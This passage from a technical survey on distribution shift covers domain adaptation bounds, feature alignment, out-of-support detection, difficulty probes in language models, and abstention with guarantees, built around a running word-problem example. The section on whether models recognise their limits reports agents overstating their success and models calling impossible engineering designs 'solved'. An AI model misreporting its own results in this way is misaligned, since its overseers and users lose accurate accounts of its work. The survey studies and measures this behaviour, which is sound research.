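Rₜ = Σ pₜ(z) Lₛ(z) + η.

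Applying their Lemma 1, which combines truncated importance weights with a full charge for poor coverage, to the first term gives

Rₜ ≤ Eₛ[w_ε(z) ℓ] + M d_ε + η,

where ℓ is now the loss on a source example, and the weights and d_ε are computed from the distributions of z.

In the square example, η is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the representation that keeps only five steps, the first term of the equation for Rₜ is 0.05 and η is about 0.47.

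Source labels and unlabelled target problems are enough to estimate every term of the bound except η. Estimating η requires Lₜ(z), which requires target labels. A method that minimises the other terms can therefore increase η, and the increase can't be detected without those labels.

Like the source labelling rule, Lₛ(z) is undefined where the source has no probability, and so is η. One has to choose a value for Lₛ(z) there, and the choice affects how much of the error counts as information loss. If φ leaves the inputs of the running example unchanged, setting Lₛ to 0 on hard problems makes η = 0.5u, and setting it to 1 makes η = 0.5u − 0.5. Johansson and colleagues state that η is always 0 for an invertible representation, which requires a third choice, based on the single labelling rule assumed in the first section.

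They suggest keeping η small by training the representation so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from the features. They conjecture that near-invertible representations lose less information. In the running example, a reconstruction penalty would discourage dropping the sixth step. It would also discourage dropping harmless details such as names, and a perfect reconstruction would restore all of the uncovered mass.

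### When aligned features guarantee errors

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning the source and target distributions makes a solvable problem unsolvable. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1.5. Before alignment, a predictor that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 labels both source and target inputs perfectly.

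The representation adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, so that both cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. The label is then 1 above 0.5 in the source but 1 below 0.5 in the target. At any given point, a prediction that is right for the source is wrong for the target, so the two error rates add up to 1, and a predictor with a source error of 4% has a target error of 96%.

Replacing each target input x with 2 − x would have aligned the distributions just as well, and the labels would have matched. Determining which alignment is right requires target labels.

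The bound based on the disagreement distance still holds in this example, but its last term, λ, rises from 0 to 1. Johansson and colleagues prove that a representation can never increase the disagreement distance or reduce λ. Training to reduce the distance may therefore not improve the bound.

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules. In their example, this term is 0.5 before the change of representation and 1 afterwards. The 0.5 depends on how they extend each rule beyond its own inputs, and would be 0 if both rules followed the perfect predictor everywhere.

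They also prove that aligned features force errors whenever the labels have different frequencies in source and target. For yes-or-no labels,

Rₛ + Rₜ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

whenever d_Y is at least d_Z. Here d_Y and d_Z are the Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1, between the source and target distributions of the labels and of the features. The proof has four steps.

1. By the triangle inequality, d_Y is at most the sum of three distances: from true to predicted labels in the source, from predicted labels in the source to predicted labels in the target, and from predicted to true labels in the target.
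2. The predictions depend only on the features, so the distance between predicted labels in source and target is at most d_Z.
3. The distance between true and predicted labels is at most √Rₛ in the source and √Rₜ in the target.
4. Hence d_Y − d_Z ≤ √Rₛ + √Rₜ, and squaring both sides gives the result.

Suppose the model in the running example only has to decide whether the answer to a word problem is above 100. The answer is above 100 for 20% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, so "yes" is correct for 20% of the source and 40% of the target. If the features have the same distribution in both, the theorem implies that the model's error rates on the source and target add up to at least 1.7%.

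A simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound. If the feature distributions are identical, the model answers "yes" equally often in source and target. "Yes" is correct for 20% of source problems, so a model with a source error of 4% says "yes" to at most 24% of problems in either domain. "Yes" is correct for 40% of target problems, so the target error is at least 16%. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) prove this for a source error of zero, where the target error is at least the difference in label frequencies, here 20%.

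Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. In their example, the label frequencies are equal and the bound is 0, but the errors add up to 1.

They also trained DANN on pairs of handwritten or photographed digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose during the first few iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although other effects of long training could have contributed.

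Johansson and colleagues found a similar problem even when the source covered the target. With all ten handwritten digits in the source, DANN did worse as they removed more digits from the target. When they kept its features but refitted the final predictor with target labels, it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on target labels. The features still contained the necessary information, but the predictor fitted to source labels used it wrongly.

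### Asking for coverage instead of equality

Overlap does not require equal distributions. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the requirement pₛ(z) = pₜ(z) with

pₜ(z) ≤ (1 + β) pₛ(z) for every z.

When β = 0, the distributions must be equal. A larger β allows some features to be more common in the target, as long as the source covers them. In the example with answers above 100, "yes" problems are twice as common in the target, so a perfect predictor requires β to be at least 1.

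One version of their method changes only which examples count in the domain classifier's objective. In each batch, it keeps the fraction 1 / (1 + β) of source examples that look most like target examples and ignores the rest. The objective then no longer penalizes source features that are rare or absent in the target.

Coverage alone does not prevent a representation from putting hard "yes" problems where the easy "no" problems are. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues make assumptions about distances:

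- The representation stretches distances by a factor of at most L.
- Source problems with different labels are at least Δ apart in the feature space.
- From every target input, a chain of target inputs leads to a source input with the same label, and each link in the chain is shorter than Δ/L.

A chain with such short links cannot jump across the gap between the two labels, so its two ends must land on the same side. With δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ for the shares of inputs that violate the coverage, separation and chain conditions, the bound for yes-or-no labels is

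Rₜ ≤ (1 + β) Rₛ + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the chain condition with pictures of cats and dogs. The source contains small and medium animals, and the target contains medium and large ones. A large dog is connected to the source through slightly smaller dogs. If all the conditions hold exactly, a source error of 4% and β = 1 guarantee a target error of at most 8%, even though the source contains no large animals.

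Word problems don't have this structure. Changing one digit can change an answer from 99 to 101, and the separation condition implies that source problems with different labels are at least Δ/L apart in the original input space. If one changed digit is the smallest possible difference between two problems, no chain can leave its starting point, because its links must be shorter than that. Every hard problem then violates the chain condition, so δ₃ is at least 0.5 and the bound is no better than the full-loss charge.

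In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the relaxed condition helped when label frequencies differed between source and target. On artificial data with equally common labels in the source and a 10:90 split in the target, accuracy was 89% without adaptation and 59% with DANN. Several relaxed versions reached 99.9%, but some did much worse, depending on β and the distance measure. The next table shows target accuracy when the labelled source is MNIST and the target is USPS, both datasets of handwritten digits. The relaxed method is the version described above with β = 4.

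| Digits in the target | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| All ten | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |

Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, go further and ignore frequencies. They measure the average distance from target points to the nearest point of the source support, add the average distance from source points to the nearest point of the target support, and train the representation to make the sum small. The sum is zero exactly when the supports are equal. In the running example, with distance measured in steps, the target-to-source average is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1.5 and the source-to-target average is 0. Their measure is the limit of a two-sided version of Wu and colleagues' condition as β goes to infinity.

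Computing such distances is difficult when there are many features, so Tong and colleagues use the single-number output of a domain classifier. An ideal classifier outputs 0 or 1 only where one of the distributions is absent. They prove that the supports match in the original space exactly when they match in the classifier's output, provided both densities stay between two positive limits on their supports. Without the lower limit, the classifier's output could come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 on inputs that both distributions cover.

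Matching the supports of every pair of small training batches is a much stricter condition than matching the full supports, so the method ended up closer to matching the distributions. Tong and colleagues solved this problem by also storing the classifier's outputs for the previous 1,000 examples.

They tested the method on digits, on photographs of objects, and on VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. The classes were equally common in the source. In the most uneven target, the most common digit made up about 65% of the images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

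| Task | Target classes | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 | Support alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | Balanced | 71.9% | 97.8% | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| USPS to MNIST | Most uneven | 71.3% | 57.8% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| STL to CIFAR | Balanced | 69.9% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| STL to CIFAR | Most uneven | 65.8% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| VisDA-2017 | Balanced | 49.5% | 75.4% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
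| VisDA-2017 | Most uneven | 45.3% | 43.1% | 50.7% | 52.5% |

Support alignment did best on the uneven targets but lost some accuracy on the balanced ones. Accuracy also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On the most uneven digit task, DANN's accuracy on its worst digit was 0.9%, compared with 68.4% for support alignment.

Requiring equal supports is still stricter than requiring overlap. Tong and colleagues note that dropping one of the two distances from their objective would make it enforce only support containment, but they leave this to future work.

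The representation that keeps only the first five steps of a word problem satisfies both coverage conditions. It meets Wu and colleagues' condition with β = 2 because its density ratio never exceeds 3, and it meets the other because its source and target supports are equal.

### Internal states that training never reached

A recurrent model has a natural representation in which long inputs can resemble short ones. It reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores what it has read in an internal state of fixed size. Its next prediction depends only on this state and the current token. Every pair of state and token that arises as the model reads a 128,000-token text might also arise in training on 2,000-token texts, even though the long text itself cannot appear in the training set.

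Many recurrent models fail on texts longer than those in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute this to "unexplored states", which the model reaches only after long texts and never encountered in training. In a recurrent Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

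Training normally starts each text from a state of zeros. To test their explanation, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained three larger Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps with other starting states, then measured how well the models predicted the next token in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
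| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state from a different text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

The closer the starting states were to those that long texts produce, the better the models did. Starting from the final state of a different text worked, even though the models never trained on an actual long text. After 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token texts kept predicting well up to 128,000 tokens.

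The result supports the idea that coverage of states can replace coverage of inputs, but the further training also changed the states. Once the 130-million-parameter model had trained on final states from other texts, the spread of its states barely grew after 2,048 tokens. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model staying among familiar states rather than learning to handle unfamiliar ones.

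Predicting the next token well is also a weaker achievement than solving a longer problem. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found gains on tasks that depend on distant parts of a text. After fine-tuning with matched noise, a model with 780 million parameters could retrieve a five-digit number hidden anywhere in 256,000 tokens. But when models were trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and tested on 300, starting the training sequences from other final states raised per-character accuracy only from 27% to 47%.

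For word problems, the state could be a running total. If solving a problem means applying one operation after another to that total, an eight-step problem is covered as long as training includes every pair of total and operation that occurs in it. Long problems can produce totals that short ones never reach, but people can reliably label a three-step problem that starts from such a total. Adding these problems would not cover an operation absent from the training data, or a problem whose eighth step refers back to the second.

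Some artificial tasks are designed so that short inputs cover every state. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), five entities start in five different states, and each operation swaps the states of two entities. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so 1,200 pairs of an arrangement and a swap cover every possible step in a sequence of any length. The models train on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with labels only for the final arrangement, and are tested on up to 80 swaps.

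Even complete coverage of the task's states does not ensure that a model learns the right rule. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) trained a recurrent network to keep the last digit of a running sum, a task with ten states and ten possible inputs. The training sequences had 5 to 20 digits. Six of ten training runs produced networks that made no errors at up to 100,000 times the training length. The other four networks applied consistent but wrong rules, with accuracies between chance and 84%. One of them settled at 67.6% accuracy only after about 2,700 digits, so a test at 100 times the longest training length, or 2,000 digits, would have ended too early to show this.

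## Detecting inputs outside the training support

A developer who cannot restore overlap may still want to know which user problems fall outside the training support, so that someone can check the model's answers to them. Many detectors are presented as doing this, but some only measure whether the mix of inputs has changed, and others are designed to predict the model's mistakes.

### Three questions with different answers

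1. Has the distribution of inputs changed between training and use?
2. Is this particular input outside the source support?
3. Will the model get this input wrong?

If a user's problem lies outside the source support, the distribution must have changed, because the source could not have produced that problem. As the table shows, this is the only case in which one answer implies another.

| Case | Distribution changed? | Outside the support? | Model wrong? |
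|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask mostly five-step problems | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A one-step problem in Roman numerals, which no training problem uses | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An eight-step shopping problem in everyday words | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| A three-step problem that the model happens to get wrong | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

A detector that reacts to unusual text will flag "What is VII plus V?" because it looks strange next to the training problems, even though a language model that has read a lot of text can probably answer it. The same detector will miss an eight-step problem about apples and bus tickets, because each of its sentences could have come from a training problem.

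### What two-sample tests reveal

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose a developer compares the average number of steps in 100 user problems with the training average of 3, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies this test to two targets from the section on full-loss bounds.

| Target | Uncovered mass | Average steps | Chance of an alarm |
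|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 steps, half of them with 5 | 0 | 3.75 | over 99% |
| 5% of problems above 5 steps | 0.05 | 3.25 | about 44% |

The test nearly always raises an alarm for the target that the source fully covers, but misses the target with a gap more than half the time. With a larger sample, it would raise an alarm for both. Checking directly for problems of more than five steps would work better, but the developer would already have to know where the support ends.

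Even a test that uses every feature of the inputs may not show from a sample whether hard problems are absent from the training distribution or merely rare in it, as the first section explained. In the running example, the uncovered mass is 0.5 if they are absent but 0 if they are rare.

Tests for shift often use a compressed description of each input, such as the output of a classifier. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that such a test cannot guarantee detection of every shift, because different input distributions can become identical after compression.

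### Four signals and what they miss

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the source distribution. A one-class model, like the one in generalized importance weighting, learns a boundary around the training inputs. Both can find the gap in the running example if the number of steps is among their features. If the features are word frequencies, the eight-step shopping problem looks normal. A density model that multiplies the probabilities of successive words gives long problems a low probability, even two-step problems with a long story. An input with low density may also be inside the support but rare.

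The second signal comes from a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from user inputs. A perfect classifier would separate the hard problems from the easy ones, but the output of the logistic regression from the section on importance weighting doesn't show where the support ends. It gives five-step problems about a 0.6 probability of coming from users, six-step problems 0.7 and ten-step problems 0.94. Harmless differences between the inputs can also hide the difference in difficulty. If users write in lower case and the training problems don't, a perfect classifier gives every user problem a probability of 1, however easy it is.

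Model confidence, usually the probability that the model gives its preferred answer, is one attempt to answer the third question. It fails when the model treats a hard problem as an easy one. The representation that keeps only the first five steps gives an eight-step problem the features of a five-step problem, so the model is equally confident about both. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large comparison from 2019 in which uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method.

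Finally, a developer can train several models that fit the labelled problems equally well and see where they disagree. If two models give different answers to a problem, at least one is wrong. But models that agree may share a mistake, such as ignoring everything after the fifth step. Disagreement also may not show which problems the deployed model gets wrong. If the hypothesis class contains both ordinary arithmetic (rule A) and the version that adds 1 after five steps (rule B), a deliberate search will find models that disagree on every hard problem, including those the deployed model solves.

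### A learned test for harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues build a test called the Detectron on such a search, adapting an earlier abstention algorithm called Rejectron. They call a shift harmful if it may weaken the model's ability to generalize.

1. Take the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a small batch of m unlabelled user inputs.
2. Train a second classifier of the same type to fit the training labels but disagree with the deployed one on the user inputs. Each user input gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
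3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with the deployed classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 batches of unseen source inputs. Raise an alarm if the users' disagreement rate is higher than in 95% of these batches.

The last step is necessary because flexible classifiers can learn to disagree on some inputs even without a shift. A variant of the test replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, which measures how uncertain the classifiers are as a group.

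The paper's theorem covers a simpler procedure that counts disagreements on n fresh inputs from each distribution. Without a shift, both counts have the same distribution, so the probability that the user count is higher is half the probability that there is no tie. This is at most

½ (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. For n = 10 the limit is 41%. If the true probability is higher, there must be covariate shift, but the theorem doesn't establish that the support has changed or that the model makes more mistakes. The practical test reuses the same user inputs for training and counting, because splitting a batch of ten would leave too few.

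Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on three shifts that reduced the original models' accuracy: photos from a newer version of a standard image collection, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart disease records from different health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Photos, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
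|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Distance from the training features | 5% / 4% | 16% / 89% | 11% / 66% |
| Training-versus-user classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Entropy of ordinary ensembles | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, entropy version | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the photos that all the classifiers agreed on, so the classifiers tended to disagree on photos that were likely to be misclassified.

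None of these shifts is from easy to hard problems. In the running example, a large network could keep its answers to easy problems and change all its answers to hard ones, so the Detectron would probably raise an alarm even for a model with u = 0. With a narrow class, the test can instead miss a harmful shift. Suppose the class contains only straight lines, but the true relation bends after five steps. Every line that fits the easy data makes nearly the same wrong predictions for hard problems, so the classifiers can hardly disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that such misses can happen for some function classes.

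### Estimating the target error from disagreement

ODD, Mishra and Liu's method from the section on assumptions, uses a similar search for a disagreeing classifier, called the critic, to estimate the error rate itself. Its estimated upper limit on the target error is the sum of the source error, the critic's extra disagreement on the target, and an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 0.034.

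An earlier version of the method from 2023 gives the critic conflicting objectives where source and target overlap. In the running example, the critic would have to agree with the model on four-step training problems and disagree with it on four-step user problems. Mishra and Liu found that this produces critics that disagree more than necessary. They therefore train a classifier to tell source from target inputs and multiply the reward for disagreeing on each target input by the estimated probability that the input came from the target, so disagreement on inputs that look like training data counts for less.

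This tightens the part of the limit that comes from covered problems but doesn't change the part that comes from hard ones. In the running example, a critic can still disagree on every hard problem, so the limit is no better than the 0.54 from the bound based on the disagreement distance. The experiments avoided such extreme critics by allowing only linear functions of the network's features or outputs.

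Mishra and Liu compared the methods on image datasets and a collection of online comments. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of cases in which the true accuracy was at least as high as predicted. These figures are for networks that did not use adversarial feature alignment.

| Method | Average gap | Valid predictions |
|---|---|---|
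| Average model confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| 2023 critic, network outputs | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD, network outputs | 11.9 | 93% |
| 2023 critic, network features | 28.4 | 100% |
| ODD, network features | 25.4 | 99% |

Confidence-based estimates were closer to the true accuracy on average but usually overstated it. ODD's limits were tighter than the older critic's, but some were invalid. With the network outputs, 7% of ODD's limits were wrong. The formula allows for a 1% failure rate, so its assumptions did not always hold.

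For networks trained with adversarial alignment, such as DANN, only 73% of ODD's output-based limits were valid. Mishra and Liu explain that alignment can remove information about the target and make the two distributions appear to overlap more than they do. ODD then discounts disagreement that it should count. In the running example, the representation that drops everything after the fifth step would cause this failure.

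### When detection can be learned

Researchers usually study out-of-distribution detection in a harder setting, where the learner has examples from the source but none from outside it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that for a single, fixed combination of source and outside distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a certain condition holds. Roughly, one predictor must be able to do as well as possible on source and outside inputs at the same time. This condition is still necessary if the learner doesn't know how common outside inputs will be.

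Suppose the source produces problems of 1 to 5 steps and the outside distribution produces problems of 4 to 10 steps. Both can produce a four-step problem, so a detector that accepts such problems makes mistakes on the outside distribution, and one that rejects them makes mistakes on the source. No detector can be perfect on both, so the condition fails. Detection is therefore unlike importance weighting, which needs the source and target to share inputs.

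If the outside distribution produces only problems of 6 to 10 steps, the rule "reject anything above five steps" is perfect, but the hypothesis class must contain such a rule. A class that can only limit the number of words would misclassify wordy easy problems as hard.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that detection can remain unlearnable even when the supports do not overlap. The paper distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size works in every case, from the weaker non-uniform kind, where the required size can depend on the case. The running example illustrates the difference. If one training problem in a thousand is hard, a sample of 3,000 contains at least one hard problem with 95% probability. If one in a million is hard, the same probability requires about 3 million. The required sample size depends on the share of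 hard problems, so no single size is enough for every share. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition.

### Signals inside language models

Language models are trained on far more text than the labelled easy problems, so they may represent difficulty in a way that simpler detectors do not. Researchers look for this representation with linear probes, which predict difficulty from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations.

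Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. The best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems for people, and 0.81 for programming problems. For school mathematics problems whose difficulty ratings came from language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58.

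That comparison uses different sets of questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same competition questions for both kinds of difficulty. The table shows the rank correlations for a mathematics model and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Model | Difficulty for people | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
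| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Predicting a model's mistakes depends on knowing its own success rate, which became harder to estimate as the model reasoned more and solved more problems. Programming results can be more encouraging. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any. Its AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length and 0.5 for chance.

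*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used activations from before the model started reasoning to separate mathematics questions the model solved from those it didn't, with 97% to 99% accuracy. The training and test questions for this result came from a random split of the same collection. Probes trained on Humanity's Last Exam also flagged at least 90% of the unsolved questions in two easier sets, but this means little without a false-alarm rate, because a probe that flagged every question would score 100%.

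They also could not train a useful probe on GSM8K, the set of school problems, alone, because the models failed on too few of its questions. Developers who have labels only for easy problems face the same difficulty. In the running example, the model fails on about 400 of the 10,000 easy problems, none of which are long.

A probe is itself a predictor trained on easy problems, so the two-rule argument applies to it no matter how many easy problems are used. Its prediction for an eight-step problem is the same under rules A and B, although the model's answer can be right under only one of them.

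Experiments on transfer to other subjects are consistent with this caution. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred reasonably well to new data in the same subject but inconsistently to other subjects. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions beat the alternatives on every other dataset except GSM8K.

### Whether language models recognize their limits

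A developer can also ask the model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except in the Claude family. In a second experiment, the models saw the results of their earlier attempts, and each new task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. After several rounds, all of them still predicted a success rate above 50%.

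An agent can still be overconfident when it judges its success after attempting a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent based on Google's Gemini predicted success on 77% of tasks after finishing them, but its true success rate was 22%.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test on problems without known answers. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it put its chance of settling at 50% or more. Of the 87 that were well defined and still open, it settled 9, or 10%, while its average stated chance was 62%.

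The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance of settling, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, and the experiment did not include conjectures that the model rated as unlikely to be settled.

Models can also recognize an impossible task without acting on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering designs with loads or speeds just below or above the physical limit. Some models rejected an impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, but reported the same design as "solved" when they had to give a full answer. When asked only about feasibility, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design and none of the feasible ones.

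Training can make models refuse more often instead of giving wrong answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. The training method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and also turns failed attempts into examples of refusals. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on 66% of the puzzles it did not solve. Training reduced this to 7% without lowering accuracy. The training puzzles covered all the difficulty levels in the test, so the Countdown results involve no gap in the support. On Sudoku, which this training did not include, the share fell only from 89% to 43%.

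## Abstaining with guarantees

No learner can guarantee few errors on hard problems that its training data don't cover if it must answer all of them. If it can abstain, it can guarantee few wrong answers by rejecting the problems it might get wrong. This weaker guarantee can hold for any source and target distributions, but it still depends on an assumption about the labelling rule, and it allows the learner to reject every hard problem.

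### Few errors on the target, few rejections on the source

A model that rejects everything makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit rejections. No learner can keep both errors and rejections low on the target in every case. If rules A and B from the two-rule argument are both possible, a model can avoid errors on hard problems under both rules only by rejecting those problems. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits rejections on the source distribution, P, instead of the target distribution, Q. The paper calls this framework PQ learning, after the two distributions.

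The learner receives n labelled source problems and n unlabelled target problems. It also knows a class of yes-or-no rules that contains the true one. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(share of source problems rejected) + (share of target problems answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

This must hold for every source, every target and every rule in the class.

The second share is measured over all target problems, including those the learner rejects. A learner that rejects 98% of target problems and answers another 1% incorrectly can satisfy the condition with ε = 0.01, although half of its answers are wrong.

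### An example with difficulty scores

Goldwasser and colleagues include an example with intervals on a line, which can represent ranges of difficulty. Suppose the task is to decide whether a problem suits a particular exam, and a problem is suitable if its difficulty score lies between two unknown limits. Training problems have scores from 0 to 5, and users' problems have scores from 0 to 10.

| Training labels | What the learner can do with scores above 5 |
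|---|---|
| "Yes" from 2 to 4, "no" on both sides | Answer "no" to all of them |
| "Yes" from 2 to 5, "no" below 2 | Reject all of them, because the upper limit could be anywhere |
| All "no" | Reject them if there are more than a chosen number k, otherwise answer "no" |

In the first case, the easy labels determine the answers to the hard problems even though the two sets of problems don't overlap, because the "yes" answers form a single interval and can't resume once it ends. The learner only has to abstain in the narrow gaps between the outermost "yes" and the nearest "no" on each side.

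The third case shows why the learner needs unlabelled target problems. If all the training labels are "no", the true interval must lie between two neighbouring training scores, below the lowest score, or above the highest. Rejecting every such gap would mean rejecting practically every new problem, even without a shift. Answering "no" in every gap is also risky, because the users' problems might all fall in the gap that contains the interval. The learner can use the unlabelled problems to find the gaps that contain more than k users' problems. If it rejects those gaps and answers "no" elsewhere, it makes at most k errors on the users' problems.

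### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, which the Detectron in the previous section adapts, extends this idea to other classes.

1. Train a predictor h on the labelled source problems. The class contains the true rule, so h can fit every label.
2. Search the class for a rival to h. A rival's score is the share of target problems, among those not yet rejected, on which it disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training problems on which it disagrees.
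3. If the best score is above ε, reject every input on which that rival and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the remaining inputs.

One disagreement with h on the training problems lowers a rival's score by more than disagreeing on the whole target sample could raise it, so the highest-scoring rival agrees with h on all the training problems. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

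The developer can do the search with ordinary training. The dataset has n + 1 copies of each training problem, labelled with h's answer, and one copy of each remaining target problem, labelled with the opposite answer. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival.

In the running example, suppose the model only has to decide whether the answer to a word problem is odd. Rule B adds 1 after five steps, so it gives the opposite answer to rule A on every hard problem. If the class contains both rules and h is rule A, then rule B agrees with h on all easy problems and disagrees on the hard half of the users' problems. Rejectron rejects that half, so it avoids errors there whichever rule is correct.

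Errors are rare because the true rule agrees with h on every training problem, which makes it a possible rival. When the search stops, no such rival disagrees with h on more than ε of the target sample, so h answers at most ε of it wrongly. Source rejections are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training problem and at most 1/ε rivals define the region it rejects. A region that simple is unlikely to contain many source problems but no training problems.

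### How much data the guarantee needs

The required sample size depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals, d is 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of the source and answers at most 2ε* of the target wrongly, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

When the classifiers are intervals, 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, a source rejection rate of at most 13% and a target error rate of at most 26%. With a million of each, the limits are 1.5% and 3.1%. If a neural network can fit any set of labels on its n training problems, its VC dimension d is at least n and the bound is above 1.

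Apart from logarithmic factors, ε* shrinks like √(d/n). Ordinary learning without a shift has error of order d/n, which is much smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot avoid the slower rate in general.

Suppose the source is spread evenly over 80,000 problems and the target over 400 of them. The correct answer is "yes" for two of the 400 and "no" for everything else. A learner with 10,000 labelled source problems has seen about 47 of the 400. It can reject the other 353, which make up 0.44% of the source, or answer "no" to all of them, which gives an average target error of 0.44%. Answering "yes" to them would be far worse. For comparison, d/n is 0.02%.

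Overlap holds in this construction, with a density ratio of 200. The proof holds even if the learner knows both distributions exactly, so more unlabelled problems would not help. A second lower bound, for test inputs chosen by an adversary, shows that the number of unlabelled inputs must also grow at least as fast as d/ε².

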